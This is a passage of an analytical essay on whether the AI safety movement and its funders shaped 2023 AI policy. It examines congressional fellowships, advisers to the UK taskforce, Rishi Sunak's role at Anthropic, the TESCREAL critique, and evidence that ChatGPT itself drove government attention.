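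That leaves a fellow, an office and a bill that the fellow's distant funder might well like. This is better evidence than a list of placements because it connects particular people to a particular subject. But anyone who works at an export control bureau will study export controls, and plenty of Republicans favour them for purely military reasons. To show influence, a reporter would need something like an early draft, or a colleague who remembered the office's position before the fellow arrived.

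The case also fits badly with the complaint that fellows serve the AI industry. The Examiner quotes Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, as saying that the AI industry is "inserting its staffers into Congress". But Banks's letters targeted Nvidia, one of the richest companies in that industry, and the bill would have limited Nvidia's freedom to choose its customers, though American companies that buy chips might have gained. AI companies want different things from government, so not every rule that affects the industry can benefit all of it.

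Horizon had by then placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. A person close to it told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The newspaper's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* later made a similar charge about the Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms and names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. However, one of the articles it cites is a fellow's report that AI had made a Chinese firm's research more efficient, which is not obviously the coverage a donor worried about AI would want.

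Critics have cited the same payments as evidence that the movement is too soft on technology companies and, more recently, that it is too hard on them. In 2023 they feared that the fellows would distract Congress from rules that would restrain the companies immediately. By 2025 a conservative newspaper was suspicious of the fellows because their work might lead to more restrictions. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Horizon still runs its fellowship, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invites students to apply for the 2027 class.

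### The advisers to Britain's taskforce

In Britain the press asked about Ian Hogarth's Frontier AI Taskforce, the body that became the AI Safety Institute. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, wrote a briefing on the taskforce's advisers and researchers, which formed the basis of Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. It concentrated on four people:

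- Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company, and was on sabbatical from it. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind, had invested in it in 2017 and were among the investors in a £130 million round in 2022.
- Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in AI, founded the Mila institute in Montreal, to which Google had given about $10 million in three grants since 2016.
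- David Krueger, an AI researcher, had received about $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism.
- Paul Christiano had led a safety team at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, he was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with Karnofsky.

Readers can check these connections for themselves. For the one involving Christiano, The Citizens link to Open Philanthropy's own page about the grant, which has a section disclosing such relationships. Byline Times is less precise about some details. It says Krueger "personally" received the $2.3 million, but the briefing only lists grants, and grants to academics commonly pay for students and equipment.

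Christiano's case is the strongest because it involves an official decision that could benefit an adviser's organisation. The taskforce had partnered with the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded and Karnofsky advised. Any public body would want to know whether Christiano had taken part in that decision. The taskforce had said that all its appointments would comply with the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, the department did not reply. It should have replied, because an ordinary statement of who had withdrawn from which decisions would have answered much of the criticism.

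The claim about policy is weaker. The Citizens attribute the summit's focus on extreme risks to the "combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" on the people running it. But Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, and the taskforce did not name Bengio, Christiano and Krueger until September. They may have affected the taskforce's work, but they joined too late to have caused the government's change of direction. The advisory board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, neither of whom the briefing mentions.

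The money also didn't reliably predict what its recipients wanted. Bengio had signed the pause letter, which applied to Google as much as to OpenAI, so if Google's grants to Mila were meant to buy a friendly adviser, they failed. The Citizens end each case with questions, such as why the government had not chosen experts with a different outlook. This is a good question about the range of advice, whether or not anyone was bought.

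Hassabis could speak to two successive governments in person, and a past investment in an adviser's firm could hardly have improved that access. He briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and in November 2024, according to the New Statesman (2026), the science minister brought him in to address Keir Starmer's cabinet.

### Sunak's job at Anthropic

As prime minister, Sunak met AI companies, held a summit on the dangers they described and declined to rush into regulation. In 2025 he took a paid, part-time job as a senior adviser to one of them, Anthropic, which seems to complete the capture account.

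The official assessment of Sunak's job at Anthropic is *Business Appointment Application* (2025), by the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised former ministers on jobs they wanted to take. The committee found that Sunak had met Anthropic only once while in office, at the round table with other AI companies in May 2023, apart from possible encounters at large events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. Sunak said the company had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did as prime minister.

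It still saw risks, because Sunak had introduced policies that might have helped companies like Anthropic and had learned things in office that might still be useful. For two years from the day he left office, it therefore told him:

- not to lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his contacts there to the company's advantage;
- not to start any contact with the government on its behalf;
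- not to advise it on bids or contracts relating to the government's work;
- to confine himself to strategy, economics and geopolitics, where these did not conflict with his time in office.

The committee also told Sunak never to use privileged information from his time in office. He left office in July 2024, so the two-year conditions lapsed in July 2026, about ten months after the committee's letter. Members of Parliament remain under a separate ban on paid lobbying.

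A job that Sunak took in 2025 could have affected what he did in 2023 only if he expected it, or something like it, and there is no evidence that he did. A more general worry is that ministers who know how often technology companies hire former politicians may go easy on all of them. The committee's inquiry is good evidence against a bargain, but it was not designed to detect that kind of leniency. The committee asked about favours to one company, and relied largely on what Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office told it.

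### Other fellowships and ordinary lobbying

Like Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a private scientific society, supplied Congress with AI staff. Akin Gump, a law and lobbying firm, described the placements in September 2023, a month before Politico's investigation. Its *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists six AAAS fellows working on AI for five senators and the Senate Banking Committee. Two of the senators, Heinrich and Rounds, also had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft and Google were supporting the AAAS programme, and Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relayed the same fear, that companies were paying for the people who would help to regulate them.

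This comparison suggests that without Open Philanthropy, at least two of Schumer's three allies would still have had a technical adviser paid by somebody else, and the money might have come from companies with a direct stake in the outcome. It also supports Horizon's claim about the shortage of experts, whom Congress seems to have been in a hurry to hire. The machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff (2026), who became Senator Mark Kelly's AI adviser through the AAAS programme, had an interview on 15 August 2023, received a job offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August.

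The two programmes had some links, however. Wagstaff's list of the AAAS group includes people who had worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta, but also one from GovAI, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Horizon has given $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, which also places technologists in Congress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Few people know about AI and want to work in government, and it would be difficult to staff an office from this group without hiring someone with ties to either the companies or the safety movement.

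Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, as Lazzaro points out. That is about 26 times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The comparison somewhat understates Horizon's relative influence, because the companies were also lobbying about competition, privacy, tax and other issues, and because a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting while a fellow sits in the office where the staff discuss the draft. A dollar spent on a fellow may well buy more influence over a bill than a dollar spent on a lobbyist, but it would have to buy far more for Horizon to match the five companies.

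The companies have since pursued congressional staff in other ways. A group with many AI lobbyists among its members has paid for House and Senate aides to visit technology companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026). *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes another trip, on which a dozen aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung in Austin while Congress was preparing to consider an AI bill. These companies were asking Congress to override state AI laws. The industry also spends on elections. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that political groups had $100 million in backing in 2025, some of it from OpenAI's president,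 Greg Brockman.

None of this excuses a conflict of interest at Horizon, but it is hard to attribute American AI policy mainly to the fellows when companies with far more money were lobbying the same offices. Zwetsloot has said that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs its own permanent technical staff. Horizon's critics ought to agree, since senators who could pay for their own AI advisers would have much less reason to borrow them from a foundation or from Microsoft.

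## The TESCREAL critique: influence through ideology

People can also influence a government by persuading it which dangers are real, which is harder to trace than a fellow's salary. The best-known critique of this kind of influence comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher. They argue that one family of ideologies lies behind both the race to build advanced AI and the campaign to make it safe. Torres spent ten years in the movement they now criticise and worked on AI safety for much of that time.

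The name for this family, TESCREAL, was in public use before the full argument appeared. Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. In April 2024, Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle* in the journal First Monday. They asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most or all human intellectual work. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they drew on the writings of leading figures, press investigations of money and organisations, and histories of eugenics.

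### The seven ideologies

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become something more than human.
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian form of transhumanism, dating from the late 1980s, that wants intelligence, order and lifespans to grow without limit.
- **Singularitarianism:** AI that improves itself will soon overtake humans and change the world faster than anyone can follow.
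- **Cosmism:** in its modern form, the hope that our descendants, some of them digital, will spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
- **Rationalism:** a community around the blog LessWrong whose members try to reason better and worry a great deal about AI.
- **Effective altruism:** the movement behind much of AI safety's funding, which at first concentrated on global poverty.
- **Longtermism:** the priority on the far future, which philosophers at Oxford worked into a systematic doctrine in the late 2010s.

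### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres begin with the overlap in people and ideas among the seven TESCREAL ideologies. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows their paper closely, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky under three of them: he was an Extropian, set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 and founded LessWrong in 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and longtermists later built on his work on existential risk.

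The paper then traces these ideas back to eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from having any. The biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. They argue that the old prejudices survived along with the ambition to improve people, and point to the movement's preoccupation with IQ. For example, they cite an internal scoring system, described by the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, that would have deducted points from a person of average IQ.

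AGI is central to all seven ideologies. Their adherents expect it to end disease, extend life indefinitely and carry us into space if it shares human values, and to kill everybody if it does not. Either way, they believe it would be the most important thing anyone ever built, and Gebru and Torres argue that this belief led to the founding of the leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis won Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind after the Singularity Summit of 2010. Thiel, Elon Musk and Sam Altman were among those who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

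Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for what AI companies do, and that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. The first claim is plausible for the founders, several of whom talked about superhuman AI long before there was money in it. The second is harder to believe, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of Google's research on machine translation, and a company with ordinary commercial motives would probably have noticed what it could do.

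### Safety as part of the project

Gebru and Torres see safety work as part of AI companies' project rather than a restraint on it, because a company that warns about AGI can pose as humanity's guardian while continuing to build it. They write that the language of safety lets such companies keep "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, and a system meant to do everything has no specific job to test it against. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety tests to match. This advice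 does not depend on their claims about eugenics, and someone who fears human extinction from AI could also accept it.

Gebru and Torres count Musk, Thiel, Altman, Andreessen and Dustin Moskovitz among the current and former billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies. But they set out to explain why companies are racing to build AGI, and they address their advice to researchers. Explaining why Britain held an AI safety summit, or why Biden signed an executive order on AI, requires extending their argument from companies to governments.

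### Capture without bribery

Extended in this way, the argument is very different from the allegations about fellows and conflicts of interest, which require somebody to pay for access or stand to gain. It can hold even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a minister asks several experts what to worry about, and all of them understand "AI risk" to mean catastrophe caused by the most powerful models. A faulty algorithm that cuts off people's welfare payments will never reach the agenda. Sincere believers can capture policy because they define which risks count, and officials may trust them more because they are sincere.

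This falls outside Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, but scholars of technology describe it in other terms. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyses how stories about AI risk constrain governments. It uses the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of the future that shapes what institutions fund and regulate.

Torres's best example is the part of existential risk that concerns the loss of humanity's prospects. In longtermist writing, Torres says, those prospects include becoming posthuman and settling space, so staying as we are would count as a catastrophe. "Humanity" can also include our posthuman descendants, in which case our own species could vanish without that counting as human extinction. Officials should ask what an adviser means by these words. But the statement that the three company heads signed in May 2023 referred simply to extinction, and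 a minister could agree with it without wanting to settle space.

### How the community forms its views

First Monday published the TESCREAL paper in a special issue on ideology and power in AI, together with a study of how AI safety's ideas develop and spread. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They started in 2022 by looking at who received money from Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund, and went on to analyse four parts of the community's life:

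- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers find both ideas and jobs;
- forecasting of AI's progress and dangers;
- safety research;
- prize competitions.

Ahmed described the results, and her interviews with people in the field, in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Recruits tended to have studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some were philosophers. They read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others built on it very quickly. Many then went to work for AI companies, universities or policy organisations, a dispersal that, according to the study, "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI".

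Most of the people Ahmed interviewed struck her as "very earnest". Not all of them were longtermists or called themselves effective altruists, and she remembers people wearing the movement's merchandise while saying they just liked the community. She was more critical of the movement's openness, telling Hendrix that she and her colleagues had found forum posts in which people advised each other not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism.

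This kind of study can show how a community works, but not how much it changes the world outside. Much of what Ahmed and her colleagues found is also true of other professions. Economists, for example, read the same textbooks, trust the same methods and go to work in the same finance ministries. The finding matters most for officials who cannot judge technical arguments themselves and so count how many experts agree. Ten advisers who learned about AI risk from the same books and forums do not provide ten independent opinions. Transformer, a publication sympathetic to the field, has published a related complaint. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers gave up some of academia's strengths by building a separate intellectual world.

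Ahmed and her colleagues write that talk of existential risk "has spurred policy-makers on both sides of the Atlantic" to turn to the community for solutions. On Overthink, however, Ahmed attributed the surge of concern mainly to the release of ChatGPT, after which sceptics on the community's fringes suddenly became worried. If she is right, ChatGPT prompted the concern and the community then offered solutions. Open Philanthropy gives a similar account of its own strategy, but regards the result as a success.

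### A narrower objection from AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, objects to longtermist influence without drawing on the history of eugenics. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and that future people matter, but they object to how longtermists reason about them.

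Critics accuse longtermists of treating AGI as inevitable. They argue that governments then ask how to align a superintelligence with human values instead of asking which AI systems people want, who should build them, and under what limits.

Their second complaint is false precision. Longtermists often multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, and the number of possible future people is so large that it can outweigh every other consideration. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. By that estimate, an action that lowers the risk of losing this future by one part in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives, more than 100 million times the present population of the Earth. This calculation ranks such an action above any hospital or civil rights law, even though both of the numbers in it are guesses.

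Loi and colleagues add that such sums only look neutral. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but the method leaves out the idea that some rights should never be traded away. It may also handle the long term badly by its own standards. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy and that weak democracies could fail to cooperate, which could leave the world unable to deal with an existential threat. Longtermists may neglect this path to disaster because it is hard to model, although Loi and colleagues admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

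They also think that longtermism has outsized resources, and cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research. One explanation they give is that technology companies benefit from discussing risks that do not threaten their current business. The risk of a distant superintelligence fits this explanation, but the pause letter directly threatened that business.

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives a good reply to the argument about enormous numbers. People who worry about AI generally expect it to become dangerous within decades, and do not think the chance is tiny. If they are right, the eight billion people now alive are reason enough to act, without multiplying anything by 10⁵⁸. The disagreement would then be less about ethics than about facts, such as how soon dangerous AI will arrive and how likely it is to escape control.

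### Do the seven belong together?

Brennan wrote for Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, but concedes that the acronym is useful to outsiders. Brennan argues that a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, despite their quarrels, both believe in voting, free speech and equal laws. Similarly, many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely state: that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to the stars.

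Brennan objects that Torres treats these background assumptions as a single creed, as if anyone who accepts one of the seven accepts them all. An effective altruist can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman. Muehlhauser did not find agreement among longtermists about AI policy, which is further evidence against a common programme.

Gebru and Torres anticipated part of this. They write that many people working on AGI do not share the ideologies or do not realise how close they are to them, and Torres mentions contacts at DeepMind who are critical of the outlook. They claim that the ideologies drive the race anyway, through the people who founded and funded the companies. This is a reasonable answer for companies, because a founder's beliefs can set the direction for thousands of employees who do not share them. It doesn't apply as easily to governments.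 To show that the ideologies influenced the White House, one would have to identify the people there who had a role like a founder's and show what they believed.

### Whether origins bear on truth

Some critics in AI ethics go further and conclude from the history that these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which surveys the quarrel between researchers in the two fields.

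This fails as an argument about facts. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, and his being a eugenicist doesn't make correlations false. Whether an AI system could help make a weapon or resist being switched off depends on the system.

Origins matter more to an argument about values, and Gebru and Torres argue that the discriminatory attitudes are still present. If people who rank others by intelligence design a future for everyone, those at the bottom of the ranking have good reason to ask where they fit in. Torres complains that writers in this tradition almost never consider what the future should look like from the perspective of, for example, indigenous communities, Islam or disabled people. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on both First Monday papers, argues that the "humanity" these utopias promise to liberate does not include Black and other marginalised people.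 This is a serious objection to letting a small group choose the goals of AI policy, but it is not a reason to skip safety tests.

Brennan exaggerates in claiming that Torres's critique rests on a complete rejection of technological progress. The First Monday paper recommends building AI for defined tasks, and Torres told Hendrix that criticism is needed to get the full benefit of technology. Torres has, however, written elsewhere about slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan is right to ask what would be lost by doing that.

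### One bundle, opposite policies

Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the TESCREAL bundle, though the two men disagree about whether to restrain AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths, and opposes restraints on it.

Torres answers that the two camps disagree about timing and danger but want the same future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgment that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Torres told Hendrix that even the most extreme pessimists want AGI as soon as it is safe, because they expect it to bring immortality and let humanity reach the stars. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly presents Andreessen's case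 for speed as a longtermist obligation. But Andreessen hopes to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and people can want that without caring about the far future.

Torres may well be right about what these people ultimately hope for, but they disagree about decisions governments face now, such as whether to license a model. Yudkowsky wants AI shut down, while Andreessen wants it left alone. An ideology that can produce both demands can't explain why a government chose either course. At most, it explains why ministers heard so much from these two camps and so little from people who thought AGI was the wrong subject.

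### From belief to decision

The argument still needs evidence that these beliefs changed a particular government decision. The evidence so far shows that the community's language and people reached governments. Hendrix recalls that at one of Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, the senator asked each guest for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Yet when Schumer's group published its plan for AI policy in May 2024, *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) reports, the headlines were about its focus on innovation. The plan did have a section on guarding against risks. Frazier, a law professor who held a Tarbell fellowship that year, thinks the community has shaped public debate but that its ultimate effect remains to be seen.

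Something similar happened in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, alluded to extinction risk in her main speech of 2023. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank that is very critical of longtermism, noted with relief that the AI Act did not mention it. The Act's preamble does mention problems in controlling advanced models, so the concern was not wholly absent, but this falls far short of basing the law on longtermist premises.

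AlgorithmWatch names one channel, the Open Philanthropy fellow in Martin Heinrich's office, and says this "demonstrates direct institutional influence". The fellow's position shows a connection but doesn't establish direct influence, since Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019 and Schumer had an obvious reason to choose him with or without the fellow.

Ahmed comes closest to naming a government decision that the ideology influenced. She told Overthink that safety advocates had warned policymakers about people using large amounts of computing power to make biological weapons, and she connected this with Biden's executive order, which used a defence law to regulate AI. The timing and subject of the order fit her account. But biological weapons were already a national security priority, as Tantum Collins pointed out, and officials could want to know what a new model could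 do without caring about the distant future. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need testimony from an official who changed the order after talking to a safety advocate and would not have done so on security grounds alone.

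## The ChatGPT account: a shock that would have moved governments anyway

Some people inside the safety movement doubt that it had much to do with the events of 2023. In a post on the effective altruists' forum that November, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, listed recent events including Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit, a congressional hearing on AI risk, the extinction statement, the pause letter and a great deal of press coverage. He argued from the timing that these events were "mainly prompted by recent impressive developments in language models" and not by any special push from the movement.

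The movement had been pushing for years before ChatGPT. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could end mankind. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on keeping AI safe and beneficial, signed by Hawking, Elon Musk and thousands of others, but governments did nothing comparable to their response in 2023. Eight years later the same institute published the pause letter, again with Musk's signature, and within about two months the heads of AI companies had been to the White House and Downing Street. The two letters had the same organiser and a similar message, and the obvious difference is that by 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT.

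Barnett's list raises a difficulty for him, because safety nonprofits organised both the pause letter and the extinction statement. He could reply that few officials would have noticed either without ChatGPT. This is probably true, but even then the nonprofits played some part in what happened.

### Do governments regulate frightening technologies by default?

Barnett attacked what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the belief that society would ignore the arrival of dangerous AI unless the safety movement intervened. He attributed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in a 2011 debate imagined a small team building a superhuman AI in a basement. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that there would be no "fire alarm" for such a system, meaning no event after which everyone could see that everyone else took the danger seriously. As late as 2022, another safety researcher wrote a scenario in which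 somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. A reader objected that people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a mysterious technology that was getting more powerful every year. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened the objection, because governments had reacted strongly to AI that had so far done little harm.

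Barnett's premise is that governments regulate frightening new technologies by default. He expected this to hold for AI because people think ahead, often listen to experts and naturally care about not being killed by machines, and because AI would improve visibly over years, leaving time to study its failures. He did not expect the rules to be wise. In 1998, for example, Congress made it illegal to get around digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who were not infringing copyright. He therefore advised the movement to worry less about whether regulation would come and more about whether it would be good.

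History partly supports him. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton had barred federal funding for human cloning, and within a year European governments were signing a treaty against it. Bioethicists had discussed cloning for decades, but people found it disturbing without a billionaire's network to explain why. Congress, however, has never passed a federal ban on human cloning, nor a comprehensive law on social media despite many years of alarm about it. Governments do seem to react by default, often with measures that a president or minister can take alone, but legislation is much less certain.

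### What a shock does, and what proposals do

Political scientists have studied how sudden events change policy. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three "streams" that run through government, largely independently of each other:

- **Problems:** conditions that people have come to think government should do something about, often because of a crisis or a striking statistic.
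- **Proposals:** ideas that specialists develop and revise for years, usually without knowing whether anyone will want them.
- **Politics:** elections, changes of administration and shifts in the public mood.

A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. Advocates then try to attach their proposal to the problem before attention moves on. Kingdon's best example is mass transit. Its supporters promoted much the same buses and trains first as a way to reduce traffic jams, then to reduce pollution, and then, in the energy crisis of the 1970s, to save fuel.

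Kingdon also found that presidents, leading legislators and the press have the most effect on which subjects government takes up, but that academics, civil servants and congressional staff, who are much less visible, have more effect on the options it considers. ChatGPT could have put AI on the agenda while researchers whom Open Philanthropy had supported supplied some of the options.

Thomas Birkland studied such shocks in *After Disaster* (1997). He called them "focusing events", meaning sudden, uncommon events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress took less than eighteen months to pass an oil spill law that it had failed to agree on for more than a decade. Environmental groups and sympathetic legislators were ready to use the accident.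 Hurricanes did far more damage but had less effect on federal policy, which Birkland attributes partly to the lack of a comparable group of organised advocates. Without a safety movement, ChatGPT might similarly have attracted plenty of attention but had less effect on policy.

### Attention before and after

Attention to AI jumped. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2024), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, counts mentions of AI in the world's legislatures and bills in Congress. The 2026 edition of the chapter counts witnesses at congressional hearings about AI. Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024) counts organisations that lobbied, and Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence* (2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts individual lobbyists. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the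 results of six surveys that asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned or more excited.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide | 1,247 | 2,175 | – | Stanford HAI |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 | – | Stanford HAI |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | 102 (2025) | Stanford HAI |
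| Organisations lobbying the US government on AI | 158 | 451 | – | Henshall |
| Federal lobbyists working on AI issues | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,570 (2025) | Tanglis and O'Grady |
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 38% | 52% | 52% (2026) | Pew Research Center |

ChatGPT was only a month old at the end of 2022, so that year's column covers a period almost entirely before its release. Pew's survey that year took place in mid-December, when ChatGPT was two weeks old. It found about as much concern as in November 2021, when 37% of people gave the same answer to a slightly different question. The increase came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023.

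The lobbying figures are the most informative because they include several years with little change. Tanglis and O'Grady found 1,311 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2020, 1,269 in 2021 and 1,332 in 2022, after which the number rose by two thirds in a single year. Their search was broader than Henshall's because it included self-driving cars and data centres, but both counts rose sharply at the same time. Clients hire lobbyists when they expect government to act, so if years of preparation had been gradually persuading Washington to regulate AI, some clients should have noticed before 2023.

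Legislators were already talking more about AI before ChatGPT, which sped up the trend. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, which covers 75 countries, gives 1,557 mentions for 2023, compared with 2,175 in the earlier count, so the totals depend heavily on the counting method. It also puts the increase from 2016 to 2024 at more than ninefold. Even if mentions rose as steeply in 2023 on this count as on the earlier one, they must have roughly quadrupled between 2016 and 2022.

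These figures also measure attention to AI in general. A legislator who mentions AI may be thinking about farming or fraud, and Pew's question was about daily life, not extinction. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI had risen by only seven points since December 2022, but concern had risen by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. So the overall increase came mostly from greater concern at each level of awareness, and only slightly from wider awareness. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT spread, GPT-4 came out, and the pause letter and the extinction statement both made the news, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings.

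Overall concern has hardly changed since then, although AI has become much more capable. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows an exception among people under 30, of whom 42% were mainly concerned in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among older adults, most of the change came in the first two years. This looks more like the effect of one shock than a worry that grows steadily as the technology improves.

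### Why extinction and not homework?

ChatGPT could have become popular without making anyone think of extinction. One critic of Barnett's kind of reasoning, writing on LessWrong, imagined a version of 2023 in which policymakers concluded from ChatGPT that AI was helpful and easy to control. In that scenario, respected academics and company heads declined to say in public that AI might kill everyone, and Britain held a summit on innovation. This is plausible, because the British government's first plan for its AI taskforce was largely about national capabilities and adoption.

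ChatGPT worried officials for different reasons. New York City's schools blocked it in January 2023 because pupils might cheat. Italy's data protection authority took action against it at the end of March over privacy and the lack of age checks, and OpenAI withdrew it from the country for about four weeks. China's rules for generative AI, which took effect that August, required the technology to uphold "core socialist values". ChatGPT's release explains why all these officials were dealing with AI at the same time, but not why each of them saw the danger they did.

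A demonstration of technical power can also make governments want more of it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created a space agency and spent heavily on science education rather than trying to slow the development of rockets. Anyone who attributes the government measures of 2023 to ChatGPT therefore has to explain why so many of them were about danger.

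American legislators reacted quickly, but they did not start with extinction. Representative Ted Lieu called for a dedicated AI agency in the New York Times in January 2023. In March, Senator Chris Murphy wrongly claimed in a tweet that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, and added: "Something is coming. We aren't ready." A reader supplied both examples in the comments on *The Overton Window widens*, a list of media coverage of AI risk that a safety advocate compiled that month. The reader did not know of any American policymaker who had discussed existential risk from AI. At a Senate hearing in May, Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

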